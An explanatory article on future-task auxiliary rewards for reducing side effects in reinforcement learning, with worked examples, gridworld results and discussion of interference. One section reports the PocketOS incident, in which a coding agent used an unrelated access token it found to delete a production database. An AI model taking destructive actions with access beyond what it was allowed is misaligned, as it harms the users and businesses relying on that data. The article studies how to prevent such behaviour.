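# Future-task rewards for training agents not to destroy what later tasks need

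## Why does training on one task at a time make destruction free?

A future-task reward trains an artificial agent to finish its work without ruining things that other work will need. The agent might be a small program that moves around a grid or a language model that types commands into a computer. It earns one reward for its current task and an extra reward that depends on whether later tasks are still possible from the state it leaves behind. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed this reward in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and tested it in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds of squares and objects. They set out to solve a problem that arises because agents are usually trained on one task at a time, in an environment that the trainers wipe afterwards.

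### Reward, return and the reset

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on the subject describes it as a loop between an agent and an environment. The state is a complete description of the environment at a given step. For a computer, it would include every file on the disk, every running process and every permission. At each step, the agent observes some or all of the state and takes an action. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

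What training tries to increase is the return, the total reward over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps from now is multiplied by about 0.37. An episode is one training run from a starting state to the last step, T. The trainers then reset the environment to a starting state, and the next episode begins there however badly the previous one ended.

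Nothing that happens after step T enters the sum. Suppose two runs earn identical rewards at every step, but one leaves the disk intact and the other deletes its only database backup. Their returns are equal, so training favors neither. On a real machine somebody would eventually need the backup, but in training the reset restores it before anyone does. Destruction lowers the agent's return only if the agent itself needs what it destroyed before the episode ends, such as a source file it still has to compile.

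Developers train coding agents this way today. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), each episode gets a fresh private workspace inside a sandbox, a sealed-off Linux system, and the workspace is deleted along with its processes when the episode ends. *LEGO-RL* (2026) similarly uses a new sandbox for every trial and scores the final state with automatic checks. In *SWE-Master* (2026), an agent that repairs software earns a reward of 1 if its patch passes every test in two sets, and 0 otherwise. The first set contains tests that failed before the repair, and the second contains tests that passed before it. The second set gives some protection, because an agent that breaks working code covered by those tests loses its reward, but damage that no test detects doesn't lower the reward.

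Trainers reset the sandbox so that they can compare many attempts at the same task on equal terms and so that one broken run doesn't spoil the next. Wrecking a sandbox harms nobody, but the same behavior becomes a problem when the agent works on a machine that nobody resets.

Training on one task at a time pushes an agent toward destruction when the careless way of doing the task is shorter than the careful way. If both ways earn the same return, the agent keeps whatever habits it started with, and a language model may well have picked up some caution from the human writing it learned from.

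### Side effects, irreversible effects and required deletions

A side effect is a change to the environment that the current task did not require. Krakovna and colleagues give the examples of a robot that breaks a vase while carrying a box across a room, and a program that deletes files unnecessarily while removing a computer virus. Designers usually add a penalty for each unwanted change. Krakovna and colleagues object that this is tedious and misses any side effect the designer did not foresee or observe. A list of everything an agent should leave alone also has no obvious end, and they connect this difficulty to the frame problem, an old problem in AI of how to specify everything that an action does not change.

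Whether an effect is irreversible is separate from whether it is a side effect. An effect is irreversible if no later series of actions can restore the earlier state. Many side effects are reversible. If an agent moves a settings file to the wrong folder, for example, one command can move it back. Many irreversible effects are also required by the task, so they aren't side effects. When a customer asks a company to erase their records, an agent has to delete them permanently to complete the task.

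For this reason, a reward for reversibility alone gives little protection. It is an auxiliary reward, meaning one added to the reward for the current task, and the agent receives it for still being able to get back to its starting state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the task itself makes going back impossible, the agent loses this reward whatever else it does. A cook who has broken one egg for an omelette cannot return to the start, so setting fire to the kitchen loses no further reward. Yet the fire removes far more options, meaning things that someone can still do from the present state. The cook can still bake bread or make soup after making the omelette, but not after the fire.

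On a computer, it can also be hard to tell whether a deletion is irreversible, because the agent may have no way to see whether another copy exists. A small software company publicly ran into this problem in the spring of 2026.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database those businesses relied on. The agent was the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* gives the date and this outline.

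What is known about the agent's task comes mainly from the company's founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a test version of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume with a single API call, a request from one program to another. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete anything. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old.

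According to the same account, people turned up at rental offices the next day, a Saturday, to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers still existed in the billing system but not in the restored database. None of this had anything to do with the staging task, so the agent could have received a perfect score if that task had been scored only by whether the credentials worked at the end.

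In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirmed that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and called the delete function on a production volume. The API deleted the volume immediately, whereas deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

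The bigger correction is that the data survived. The backups had looked unavailable after the deletion, but Railway also kept disaster-recovery copies at another site, and Abdelwahab reports that the customer got everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a 27 April post from Crane confirming the recovery. Earlier reports, including Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) and one by Techzine, had treated months of records as permanently lost. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API.

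So the deletion was a side effect, and it turned out to be reversible because there were copies that Crane did not know about. A small company and its customers still had to spend a weekend on emergency work.

It is much less clear why the agent did it. When Crane asked, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a reply is text generated from patterns in training data and the conversation so far. The reply is therefore weak evidence about the cause. None of these accounts traces the deletion to the way Anthropic trained the model, so the case illustrates where the loss falls when an agent destroys something outside its task, but leaves open whether training with resets contributed.

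One detail of the reply shows how a hand-written list of prohibitions can miss a way of destroying work. The agent quoted one of its standing instructions, a rule against destructive *git* commands (git is the tool programmers use to track versions of their code). The command that deleted the database was not a git command, so the rule, which anticipated only one way to destroy work, did not cover it.

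### Ten gigabytes

Too much about PocketOS is unknown for anyone to work out what return each choice would have earned. An invented case is easier to calculate. An agent has to free 10 GB on a disk that holds four things:

- a 6 GB build cache, which is a store of intermediate files that the computer can regenerate
- 5 GB of logs, which record what the system has done and which nobody can regenerate
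- a 12 GB backup of a database
- a deployment key, a tiny file that the company needs in order to publish new versions of its software.

The agent receives 1 for success and loses 0.02 for each command. Trainers often include a small penalty like this so that agents finish quickly. Rewards are not discounted, so the return for a successful run is 1 minus 0.02 times the number of commands.

| Plan | Commands | Space freed | What is missing afterwards | Return |
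|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the backup | 1 | 12 GB | the backup | 0.98 |
| B: delete the cache and the logs | 2 | 11 GB | the logs, and the cache until the next build | 0.96 |
| C: delete the cache, compress the logs to 1 GB, check that the archive opens | 3 | 10 GB | the cache until the next build | 0.94 |

All three plans succeed. The task requires the agent to remove something, but not the backup, since B and C both keep it. Deleting the backup is therefore a side effect, and it is irreversible if no other copy exists. Yet the plan that deletes it ranks first by the only measure the agent has, and Plan C, which a careful administrator would probably choose, ranks last.

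Even small gaps between the returns matter, because reinforcement learning works on differences. Suppose an agent at first tries the three plans equally often. Its average return is 0.96, and each plan's *advantage*, its return minus that average, is +0.02 for A, zero for B and −0.02 for C. Training makes the agent choose A more often and C less often. Some methods also divide these advantages by how widely the returns vary, giving about +1.22, 0 and −1.22, so a tiny difference can steer the agent as strongly as a large one. Discounting puts the careful plans at a further disadvantage, because they reach their reward later. With γ at 0.99, the three returns become 0.98, 0.950 and 0.921.

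Without the penalty for commands, all three plans would earn exactly 1. Destruction would then have no effect on the agent's reward, and which plan the agent learned would depend on its earlier habits or on luck. With the penalty, sparing the backup lowers its reward by 0.02, and sparing both the backup and the logs lowers it by 0.04.

The deployment key survives Plan A only because it is in a different folder from the backup. Deleting it separately would take another command and free almost no space. If they were in the same folder, the agent could delete the whole folder with one command and still earn 0.98. A designer who noticed that Plan A destroys the backup could penalize deleting backups, and the agent would stop choosing that plan. But the next disk might hold the only copy of someone's photographs, and the designer would have to think of those too.

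Suppose the trainers do not reset the disk. A second task begins on it exactly as the agent left it, and the task is to restore the database from its backup. This is routine after Plan B or Plan C, but after Plan A no series of commands on that disk will do it. A follow-up task is a later task that starts from the state the current task left behind. Krakovna and colleagues built their method on the observation that side effects matter because people may later want other things done in the same place. In their example, an agent that has broken the vase can get no reward on a later task of putting flowers in it. If the return for clearing the disk also depended on how well the restore could go, the missing backup would lower Plan A's return.

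## How does a reward for follow-up tasks make destruction costly?

Suppose that after the agent frees its 10 GB, someone will have one more job to do on the same disk. Three jobs are equally likely: restoring the database from its backup, tracing an old fault through the logs, and publishing a new version of the software with the deployment key. Each job is worth 1 if it is still possible after the agent's work, and 0 otherwise. The trainers average the three values, multiply the average by a weight β (beta), here 0.3, and add the result to the agent's return. β sets how much follow-up tasks count relative to the current task.

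| Plan | Return for freeing the space | Jobs still possible | Added reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the backup | 0.98 | logs, key | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20 | 1.18 |
| B: delete the cache and the logs | 0.96 | backup, key | 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.20 | 1.16 |
| C: delete the cache, compress the logs | 0.94 | backup, logs, key | 0.3 × 3/3 = 0.30 | 1.24 |

Plan C, which ranked last, now ranks first. If the agent again starts by trying the three plans equally often, its average total is about 1.193. The advantages are then +0.047 for C, −0.013 for A and −0.033 for B, so training now makes the agent choose C, the careful plan, more often. Deleting the backup lowers the agent's total reward because one of the three later jobs needs it, so nobody had to write a rule about backups.

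The required β depends on how much extra work the careful plan takes. Plan C uses two more commands than Plan A, which lowers its reward by 0.04, but it keeps one more of the three jobs possible, which adds β/3. Plan C therefore beats Plan A when β exceeds 0.12. At a β of 0.1, the agent would still delete the backup. Plan A scores higher than Plan B at every β, because each rules out one job and the jobs have equal weights. A designer who cares more about the backup than the logs would have to give the jobs unequal weights.

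The agent also loses more reward when it does more damage. If the key were in the same folder as the backup and the agent deleted the whole folder, only the job that uses the logs would still be possible, and the total would fall to 1.08.

β can be too high as well. Suppose the current task were to erase the logs, perhaps because a privacy law requires it. The agent could do this with one command and earn 0.98, but it would give up β/3. Once β is above 2.94, the agent earns more by leaving the logs alone and not doing its job.

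### The general formula

The reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed has the same structure. In a state s, the agent receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

The sum is the weighted average from the disk example, where i is a follow-up task, F(i) is its probability, and Vᵢ(s) is its value from state s. D(s) controls how much of the reward the agent receives before the current task ends.

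In the disk example a follow-up task was worth either 1 or 0. The formula also takes account of how long the task would take. Each follow-up task consists of reaching one particular state, its goal, and it pays 1 on arrival and nothing anywhere else. Its value is

Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where γ is the discount factor and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that the best possible policy needs to get from s to the goal. E stands for the expected value, an average over chance events, because in an environment with some randomness the number of steps can vary. With γ at 0.99, a goal 10 steps away is worth 0.904. A goal that no series of actions can reach is worth 0.

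Because of the discount, making a later task less convenient lowers its value slightly, while destroying what it needs lowers its value much more. Suppose tracing the fault takes five commands when the logs are untouched, which gives it a value of 0.951. Plan C compresses the logs, so somebody must unpack them first, which makes six commands and a value of 0.941. That is a loss of about 0.0095, whereas deleting the logs loses all 0.951, a hundred times as much.

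Krakovna and colleagues used the simplest distribution available for F, in which every state of the environment is equally likely to be the goal, so F(i) is 1 divided by the number of states. This distribution does not predict what people will want, but with it the designer does not have to list what to preserve, because the possible goals include states with an intact vase even if nobody thought about vases. Other distributions are possible, and choosing one is a large problem of its own.

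A drawback of spreading the weight so widely is that each goal gets very little of it. If the list had 300 jobs, including the three on the disk, and the other 297 were possible under every plan, β would have to exceed 12, rather than 0.12, for Plan C to beat Plan A. A value of β is therefore meaningful only for a particular list of follow-up tasks.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that goals of reaching a single state can stand for real work because complicated tasks usually break down into simple ones. For example, if an agent avoids breaking either of two vases, a later task that needs both is still possible. This argument works for tasks with a definite end point. It works less well for tasks that involve keeping something going, such as a server that must stay up all month, because reaching a state once is different from staying in it.

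### Why the reward is small until the task ends

D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s, and 1 − γ in every earlier state. This is because the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the current task continues for another step. If γ is 0.99, there is a 1% chance at each step that the task stops and a follow-up task begins from the agent's current state. The value of follow-up tasks is therefore multiplied by 0.01 at each earlier step and by 1 at the end, when a follow-up task is certain to begin.

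These weights add up neatly. If the task ends at step 3, the discounted weights on steps 0 to 3 are 0.01, 0.0099, 0.0098 and 0.9703, and their sum is 1. For a task that ends at any step T,

(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀ = 1

An agent that keeps every option open therefore collects the same auxiliary reward whether it finishes quickly or slowly. If D were 1 at every step, the agent would collect the full value repeatedly, for a total of up to 100 times that value when γ is 0.99, and would have a strong reason never to finish.

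Another option is to give the auxiliary reward only at the end of the task, as Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) did in *Be Considerate*. They noticed a different problem. If the follow-up tasks have negative values, the agent can avoid the loss by delaying the end of its task. They proved that the best policy will still finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalized, and finishing is possible from every state.

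A later theorem gives a deeper reason for the weighting. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, imagined an assistant that does not know the true goal of its work. At each step there is a fixed probability p that a human reveals the goal, and from then on the assistant pursues it. Until that happens, the best policy is the one that maximizes

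(1 − p) × (average reward in the present state) + p × (average value still attainable from the present state)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages cover all the goals the human might reveal. Keeping options open is then simply part of doing well on a goal that has yet to be revealed. Turner and colleagues describe the future-task reward as approximately the special case in which every possible goal is a single state and all are equally likely. The probability p does the work that 1 − γ does in D(s). But p also fixes the balance between present and later goals, whereas Krakovna and colleagues leave that balance to β, so the theorem does not settle what β should be.

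### Choosing β

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task. A reviewer of their paper asked whether such an agent would ever cook breakfast, since it might need the eggs for a cake later. If β is high enough, it would not, for the same reason that the agent in the disk example would not erase the logs. Lowering β until the agent uses the eggs fixes this.

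Krakovna described the search in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The designer starts with a weight β so high that the agent does nothing, then lowers it until the agent begins to do something useful. This is convenient because the designer only has to recognize success at the current task, not side effects. The method assumes that a wide range of weights lies between those that make the agent do nothing and those that let it ignore side effects. If the range is narrow, a designer who lowers β in large steps could skip it. Krakovna had seen a wide range in one gridworld but was unsure whether more complex environments would have one. For a real system, Krakovna expected designers to tune β in simulations that resemble the place where the agent will work.

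### Computing the reward

Krakovna and colleagues set out the calculation as a short procedure, Algorithm 1. At each step T of the current task:

1. The agent arrives in a state s_T and receives the ordinary reward for it.
2. The program draws a follow-up task at random from F.
3. Starting from s_T, the program simulates the best policy for that follow-up task. If the simulated run reaches the goal, it scores γ raised to the number of steps it took. If it runs out of time, it scores 0.
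4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of draws and averages the scores.
5. It multiplies the average by β and by D(s_T), and adds the result to the ordinary reward.
6. If the current task has ended, the episode stops. Otherwise the agent takes its next action and the procedure begins again.

The agent then learns from these combined rewards as it would from any others. (The published pseudocode counts the steps in the exponent from the start of the current task, whereas the formula for Vᵢ counts them from the state the agent has reached. The proofs use the formula.)

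The agent never has to carry out the hypothetical follow-up tasks in this procedure. Its reward depends on what the best policy could achieve from the state it reached. In the disk example, an agent that spares the backup earns the reward even if it doesn't know how to restore a database.

An estimate from a few randomly drawn tasks is right on average, but any single estimate can be far off. The chance that ten draws include no job that needs the backup is less than 2% if one job in three needs it, but about 97% if only one in 300 does. In the second case, the agent has to go through many episodes before the loss has much effect on its behavior.

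Step 3 also assumes that somebody already has the best policy for every goal. The same reviewer found this odd because a designer with all those policies would presumably also have one that avoids side effects, and would not need a special reward. This objection confuses finding the best way to reach a well-defined goal, which is a matter of learning or computation, with deciding what the goal should be, including everything the agent should leave alone. The reward is meant to ease the second problem. In practice the program needs only the values Vᵢ(s), which it can estimate without running every policy.

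The amount of computation required is a harder problem to dismiss. An exact calculation needs a value for each goal from each state, so an environment with 1,000 states requires a million values and one with 10,000 states requires a hundred million. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also tried a universal value function approximator, a neural network that takes a starting state and a goal and estimates that goal's value. One half of their tiny network turned the starting state into five numbers, the other half did the same for the goal, and the network combined the two sets into a single estimate. After every move, the network updated its estimates for 10 goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited.

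### When returning to the start is the only follow-up task

The reversibility reward is a special case of the formula, with one follow-up task that has probability 1 and the starting state as its goal. The sum then reduces to γ raised to the number of steps needed to return to that state.

In the disk example, this simpler reward works well at first. If the disk counts as restored once its files have their old contents, Plan C is the only plan that lets the disk be restored, because someone can rebuild the cache and unpack the logs. Plan C earns 0.94 + β and Plans A and B earn nothing extra, so Plan C has the highest reward whenever β exceeds 0.04.

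If the agent must also permanently erase a former customer's records, which takes one more command, the three ordinary returns become 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92. No plan that completes the task can then return to the starting state, so the reversibility reward is 0 for all three at the end, and Plan A ranks first again however large β is. The three follow-up jobs do not need the erased records, so Plan C still ranks first when the reward is based on those jobs and β is 0.3. The totals are 1.16, 1.14 and 1.22.

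Once the agent has done something it can't undo, such as breaking an egg, it has lost the whole reversibility reward, so further damage doesn't reduce its reward. With many goals, further damage still reduces the reward because it puts more of them out of reach.

One reviewer thought that reversibility still had an advantage in environments with many things to damage. A robot in a museum would need a follow-up task for every statue, whereas a single reward for returning to the starting state covers them all. This objection is weak under the uniform distribution, because the goals already include states with each statue intact, among them the starting state. It is stronger against a short list written by hand, like the three jobs on the disk, because the agent loses no reward for destroying anything the list leaves out.

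*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) had already proposed a similar measure, relative reachability. It penalizes the average loss in how easily an agent can reach each state, compared with what would have happened by default (the baseline). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalizes any change, up or down, in how well the agent could do on a set of other reward functions. With a baseline added, the future-task reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability wherever chance plays no part. Krakovna told AXRP that the future-task paper was meant more to put existing ideas on firmer ground than to introduce a new method.

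### The gridworld experiments of 2020

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether agents trained with the reward caused side effects in four small gridworlds. In each, the agent could move one square in any of four directions or stay put, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal such as a coin.

In Vase, the shortest path to the goal runs through a vase, and a slightly longer path goes around it. In Box, a box blocks the way. The quickest solution is to push it down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. The careful solution, which takes a little longer, is to push it to the right. The agent can push it back from there but ends up on the wrong side of it, so neither solution allows an exact return to the start. Box therefore tests whether a reward distinguishes a small irreversible change from a large one.

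The two Soko-coin worlds are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban. One has two boxes and two coins, and the other has three of each. The agent has to collect all the coins, which disappear when it picks them up, so the task itself is irreversible. The agent can also save time by pushing boxes into places they cannot leave.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return each action will lead to in each state. Some agents received no auxiliary reward, some received the reversibility reward, and some received the future-task reward, computed from either exact values or values estimated by the small network. Both versions of the future-task reward used samples of 10 follow-up tasks. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000 and kept the highest at which the agent still earned full reward on its task. For agents that used the network,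 they required at least 90% of the full reward.

The agents trained for 50,000 episodes in Vase and Box. In Soko-coin, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the agents with the network trained for 100,000. Krakovna and colleagues repeated the training 10 times for each exact agent and 50 times for each agent with the network. They report the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents no longer took random exploratory actions.

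| Auxiliary reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future-task, learned values | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The reversibility reward prevented the side effect in Vase, where the agent could return to the start, and made no difference in the other worlds. With exact values, the future-task reward removed every side effect in the three worlds where the calculation was feasible. These agents had also converged on the best possible policy for their combined reward, so the absence of side effects is good evidence that maximizing this reward leads an agent to avoid them in these worlds. The choice of β depended only on success at the task, so the result did not come from tuning β until the side effects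 disappeared.

In the largest world the exact method ran out of memory, so only the network could be used. The agent trained with it caused 1.04 side effects per episode, about a third as many as an agent with no auxiliary reward. The network also did worse as the worlds became harder, removing 88% of the side effects in Vase, 78% in Box, about 74% in Soko-coin with two boxes and 65% with three. Four small worlds are not enough to establish a trend, and the two versions differed in other ways, including a discount factor of 0.95 for the network and 0.99 for the exact agents. But the failures are consistent with an agent working from poor estimates of what remains possible.

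The researchers built each of these worlds to contain one known kind of side effect and tested each agent in the world where it had trained, so the results do not show how such an agent would treat a vase it had never come across. A fifth gridworld, Sushi, tested for interference, and there the reward led the agent to interfere unless the researchers added a baseline.

### What has scaled up since

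Attainable utility preservation was the first method to succeed in a much larger environment. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested it in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for creating or removing certain cells. Damage to green cells counted as its side effects and did not affect its reward.

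Nobody could calculate the value of every goal in such a game, so Turner and colleagues used just one goal. They let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress the agent's observations into a single number. They treated that number as a reward and trained a second network to estimate how much of it the agent could still obtain from each situation. In the final stage, the agent lost reward whenever an action changed this estimate relative to doing nothing.

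On four SafeLife tasks, the penalty reduced side effects to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of their level under plain PPO, a standard training algorithm. The penalized agent earned more reward on its main task than the PPO agent in two cases, about the same in one and less in one. Turner and colleagues suspect that one arbitrary goal was enough because destroying patterns makes most goals harder at once. If that is right, a modest sample of follow-up tasks might protect far more than the things those tasks directly need. But the choice of goal mattered. When they replaced the trained network that defined the goal with a random formula, the penalty worked well on one task and reduced side effects only slightly on the other three. The main comparison tested agents on the levels they had trained on, and in a separate series of runs, a high enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

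Krakovna told AXRP in 2021 that SafeLife was the most complex environment in which anyone had tested such measures. Work on the future-task formula has mostly extended the theory. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tested their 2022 theorem in two gridworlds. The original formula measures only what the agent itself could still do, so a backup would suffice even if the agent could open it and its owner could not. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues developed a version that can count what other agents will be able to do in the same environment later, so an agent that has finished with a shared tool gains by returning it. They also tested their version in a gridworld. *Low impact agency*, a 2023 review, found that even defining low impact still posed many theoretical and practical problems.

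Several projects have since applied related ideas to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) rewards a coding assistant for increasing its user's control over what happens next. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply a penalty inspired by attainable utility preservation when an agent chooses its actions, without retraining the model. *Connect the Dots* (2026) trains models on chains of tasks in the same environment, which resemble a current task with follow-ups, but its purpose is to teach models to carry knowledge forward. According to the paper, training on a chain may become no different from training on one task at a time if a model can earn full reward on each task from scratch. A chain meant to discourage destruction has a similar weakness, because it protects the backup only if some later task in the chain goes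 worse without it.

*RLVP* (2026) is the closest of these to ordinary system administration. It rewards agents for finishing a task and penalizes them for breaking listed rules, such as a rule to check a precondition before acting. Agents trained only on the outcome solved their tasks but broke the rules. With the penalties, violations fell almost to zero and success stayed high. So a language-model agent can learn restraint from an added penalty, at least when someone has written down what to penalize. The main expected advantage of the future-task reward is that nobody has to write that list, but none of these four projects trains a language model on it.

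## When does the reward make an agent protect too much?

An agent earns the future-task reward for every option that is still open, no matter who might have closed it, so it can gain by stopping other people from using things up as well as by sparing them itself. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna gave the example of a person about to eat a sandwich. Once the person has eaten it, nobody can do anything else with it, so the agent has a reason to take the sandwich away. This is interference, where a reason other than the current task leads the agent to depart from what would have happened by default.

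### A definition and a two-state example

Krakovna and colleagues described interference informally in 2018 and defined it in the 2020 paper. The definition relies on a baseline policy, a rule for acting that represents the default course of events, such as doing nothing. Suppose the agent receives no reward for its current task, only the auxiliary reward. The expected return of a policy π from the starting state s₀ is then

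W_π(s₀) = E[r_aux(s₀) + γ·r_aux(s₁) + γ²·r_aux(s₂) + …]

An interference incentive exists if any policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. An agent with no task should leave things alone, so if it can get more reward by acting, the auxiliary reward gives it a reason to interfere.

Krakovna and colleagues analyze an environment with two states, x₀ and x₁. In the sandwich example, the sandwich is still on the plate in x₀, and someone has eaten it in x₁. Under the baseline policy, the agent does nothing, the person eats the sandwich, and the environment stays in x₁ forever. The agent can instead keep the environment in x₀ by holding on to the sandwich.

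There are two possible follow-up tasks, one for each state. From x₀, the task of being in x₀ is worth 1, and the task of reaching x₁ is worth γ because it takes one step. From x₁, the first task is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. Every step has the weight 1 − γ, and the discounted weights on all the steps after the first add up to γ. The two policies therefore earn

W_baseline = r_aux(x₀) + γβ·F(1)

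W_interfere = r_aux(x₀) + γβ·[F(0) + γF(1)]

Interfering earns more if and only if F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). The left side is what the agent gains by keeping the sandwich available, and the right side is what it loses because x₁ is now one step further away. With γ at 0.99, the agent has an incentive to interfere if more than about 1% of follow-up tasks need the sandwich. The condition doesn't depend on β, so lowering β weakens the incentive relative to the current task but never removes it.

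### Adding a reference copy

The fix is to give the agent credit only for follow-up tasks that would have been possible anyway. While the agent works, the program also runs the baseline policy from the same starting state for the same number of steps. This gives two states to compare, the agent's current state s and the baseline's state s′, called the reference state. The program then draws a follow-up task and simulates two copies of the best policy for it, one starting from s and the other from s′. Whichever copy reaches the goal first waits for the other, and the task gives a reward of 1 only when both have reached it.

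Suppose chance plays no part, and the goal is n steps from s and n′ steps from s′. Both copies have arrived after max(n, n′) steps. Because γ is less than 1, a larger exponent gives a smaller number, so

Vᵢ(s, s′) = γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

A goal 10 steps from the agent and 20 steps from the reference state is worth 0.818 instead of 0.904, so the agent gets no extra reward for bringing it closer. A goal that can't be reached from the reference state is worth 0 whatever the agent does. This version creates the same incentives as relative reachability because the relative reachability penalty equals Vᵢ(s′) minus the minimum above, and the agent cannot affect Vᵢ(s′).

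In the two-state example, the sandwich task is now worth 0 after the first step because the person has eaten in the reference run. With both tasks equally likely, β = 1 and γ = 0.99, the baseline policy earns 0.495 after the first step. Interfering now earns 0.490, down from 0.985.

Proposition 2 of the paper generalizes this by showing that, in a deterministic environment, no policy has a higher W than the baseline policy. This holds because min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′)) is at most Vᵢ(s′) at every step and for every follow-up task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is in state s′, so it receives exactly Vᵢ(s′) each time. Summing over steps and tasks preserves the inequality for any β and any distribution of follow-up tasks.

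The published proof gives every step the weight 1 − γ, so it covers runs that the agent cannot end early. An agent that can end its run early would gain nothing by taking the sandwich, but it might still gain by finishing before the person eats, because the final state has most of the weight.

The drawback of this repair is that the agent loses no auxiliary reward by ruling out a follow-up task that the baseline also rules out. If a disk holding a backup is about to fail, the agent earns no auxiliary reward for rescuing the backup and loses none for deleting it before the disk fails.

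### The Sushi gridworld

Krakovna and colleagues tested the fix in a small simulated conveyor-belt restaurant. The belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, either by going straight there or by taking a longer route that knocks the sushi off the belt.

| Auxiliary reward | Interference per episode |
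|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 |
| Future-task, exact values, no baseline | 1 |
| Future-task, exact values, with baseline | 0 |
| Future-task, learned values, no baseline | 0.64 ± 0.07 |
| Future-task, learned values, with baseline | 0.05 ± 0.01 |

With exact values, the agent without a baseline interfered every time, even though this slowed its own task, while the agent with a baseline never interfered. With learned values, the baseline removed about 92% of the interference. Adding the baseline did not change the number of side effects in the other gridworlds.

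The zero for the reversibility reward is misleading because the agent cannot return to the starting state in this world whatever it does, so the reward is always 0 and has no effect on the agent's behavior. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artifact of the gridworld, and that one would normally expect a reversibility reward to cause interference.

The agents estimated what would happen if they did nothing from the times they had stayed put, and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had never tried this. The results were similar to those with an exact model. Assuming that nothing will change is much safer in a small gridworld than in an office where other people are working.

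### When chance plays a part

The proof covers only deterministic environments. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person from knocking over the vase in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

In the published procedure, chance plays out separately in the agent's run and the reference run. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives 90% of the time in each run, but it survives in both only 81% of the time. If the agent guards the vase, it always survives in the agent's run, so it survives in both 90% of the time. Guarding therefore earns more reward, so the agent again has an incentive to interfere.

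The incentive disappears if chance events turn out the same in both runs, so that the person knocks over the vase in both or in neither. Doing nothing and guarding the vase then both score 90%, while breaking it scores 0. In a simulation, the program can do this by reusing the random seed, the number that determines every chance event. The paper suggests this but says it is unclear how to do so outside a simulation, and Krakovna told AXRP that the answer was not very satisfying.

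*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses the same kind of comparison to define harm and shows why the comparison is hard to make in practice. In its example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but only the second kills patients who would have lived without it, and they make up 10% of everyone who receives it. Survival rates can't show this difference. Finding it requires a causal model of the disease and the treatments to work out what would have happened to each patient.

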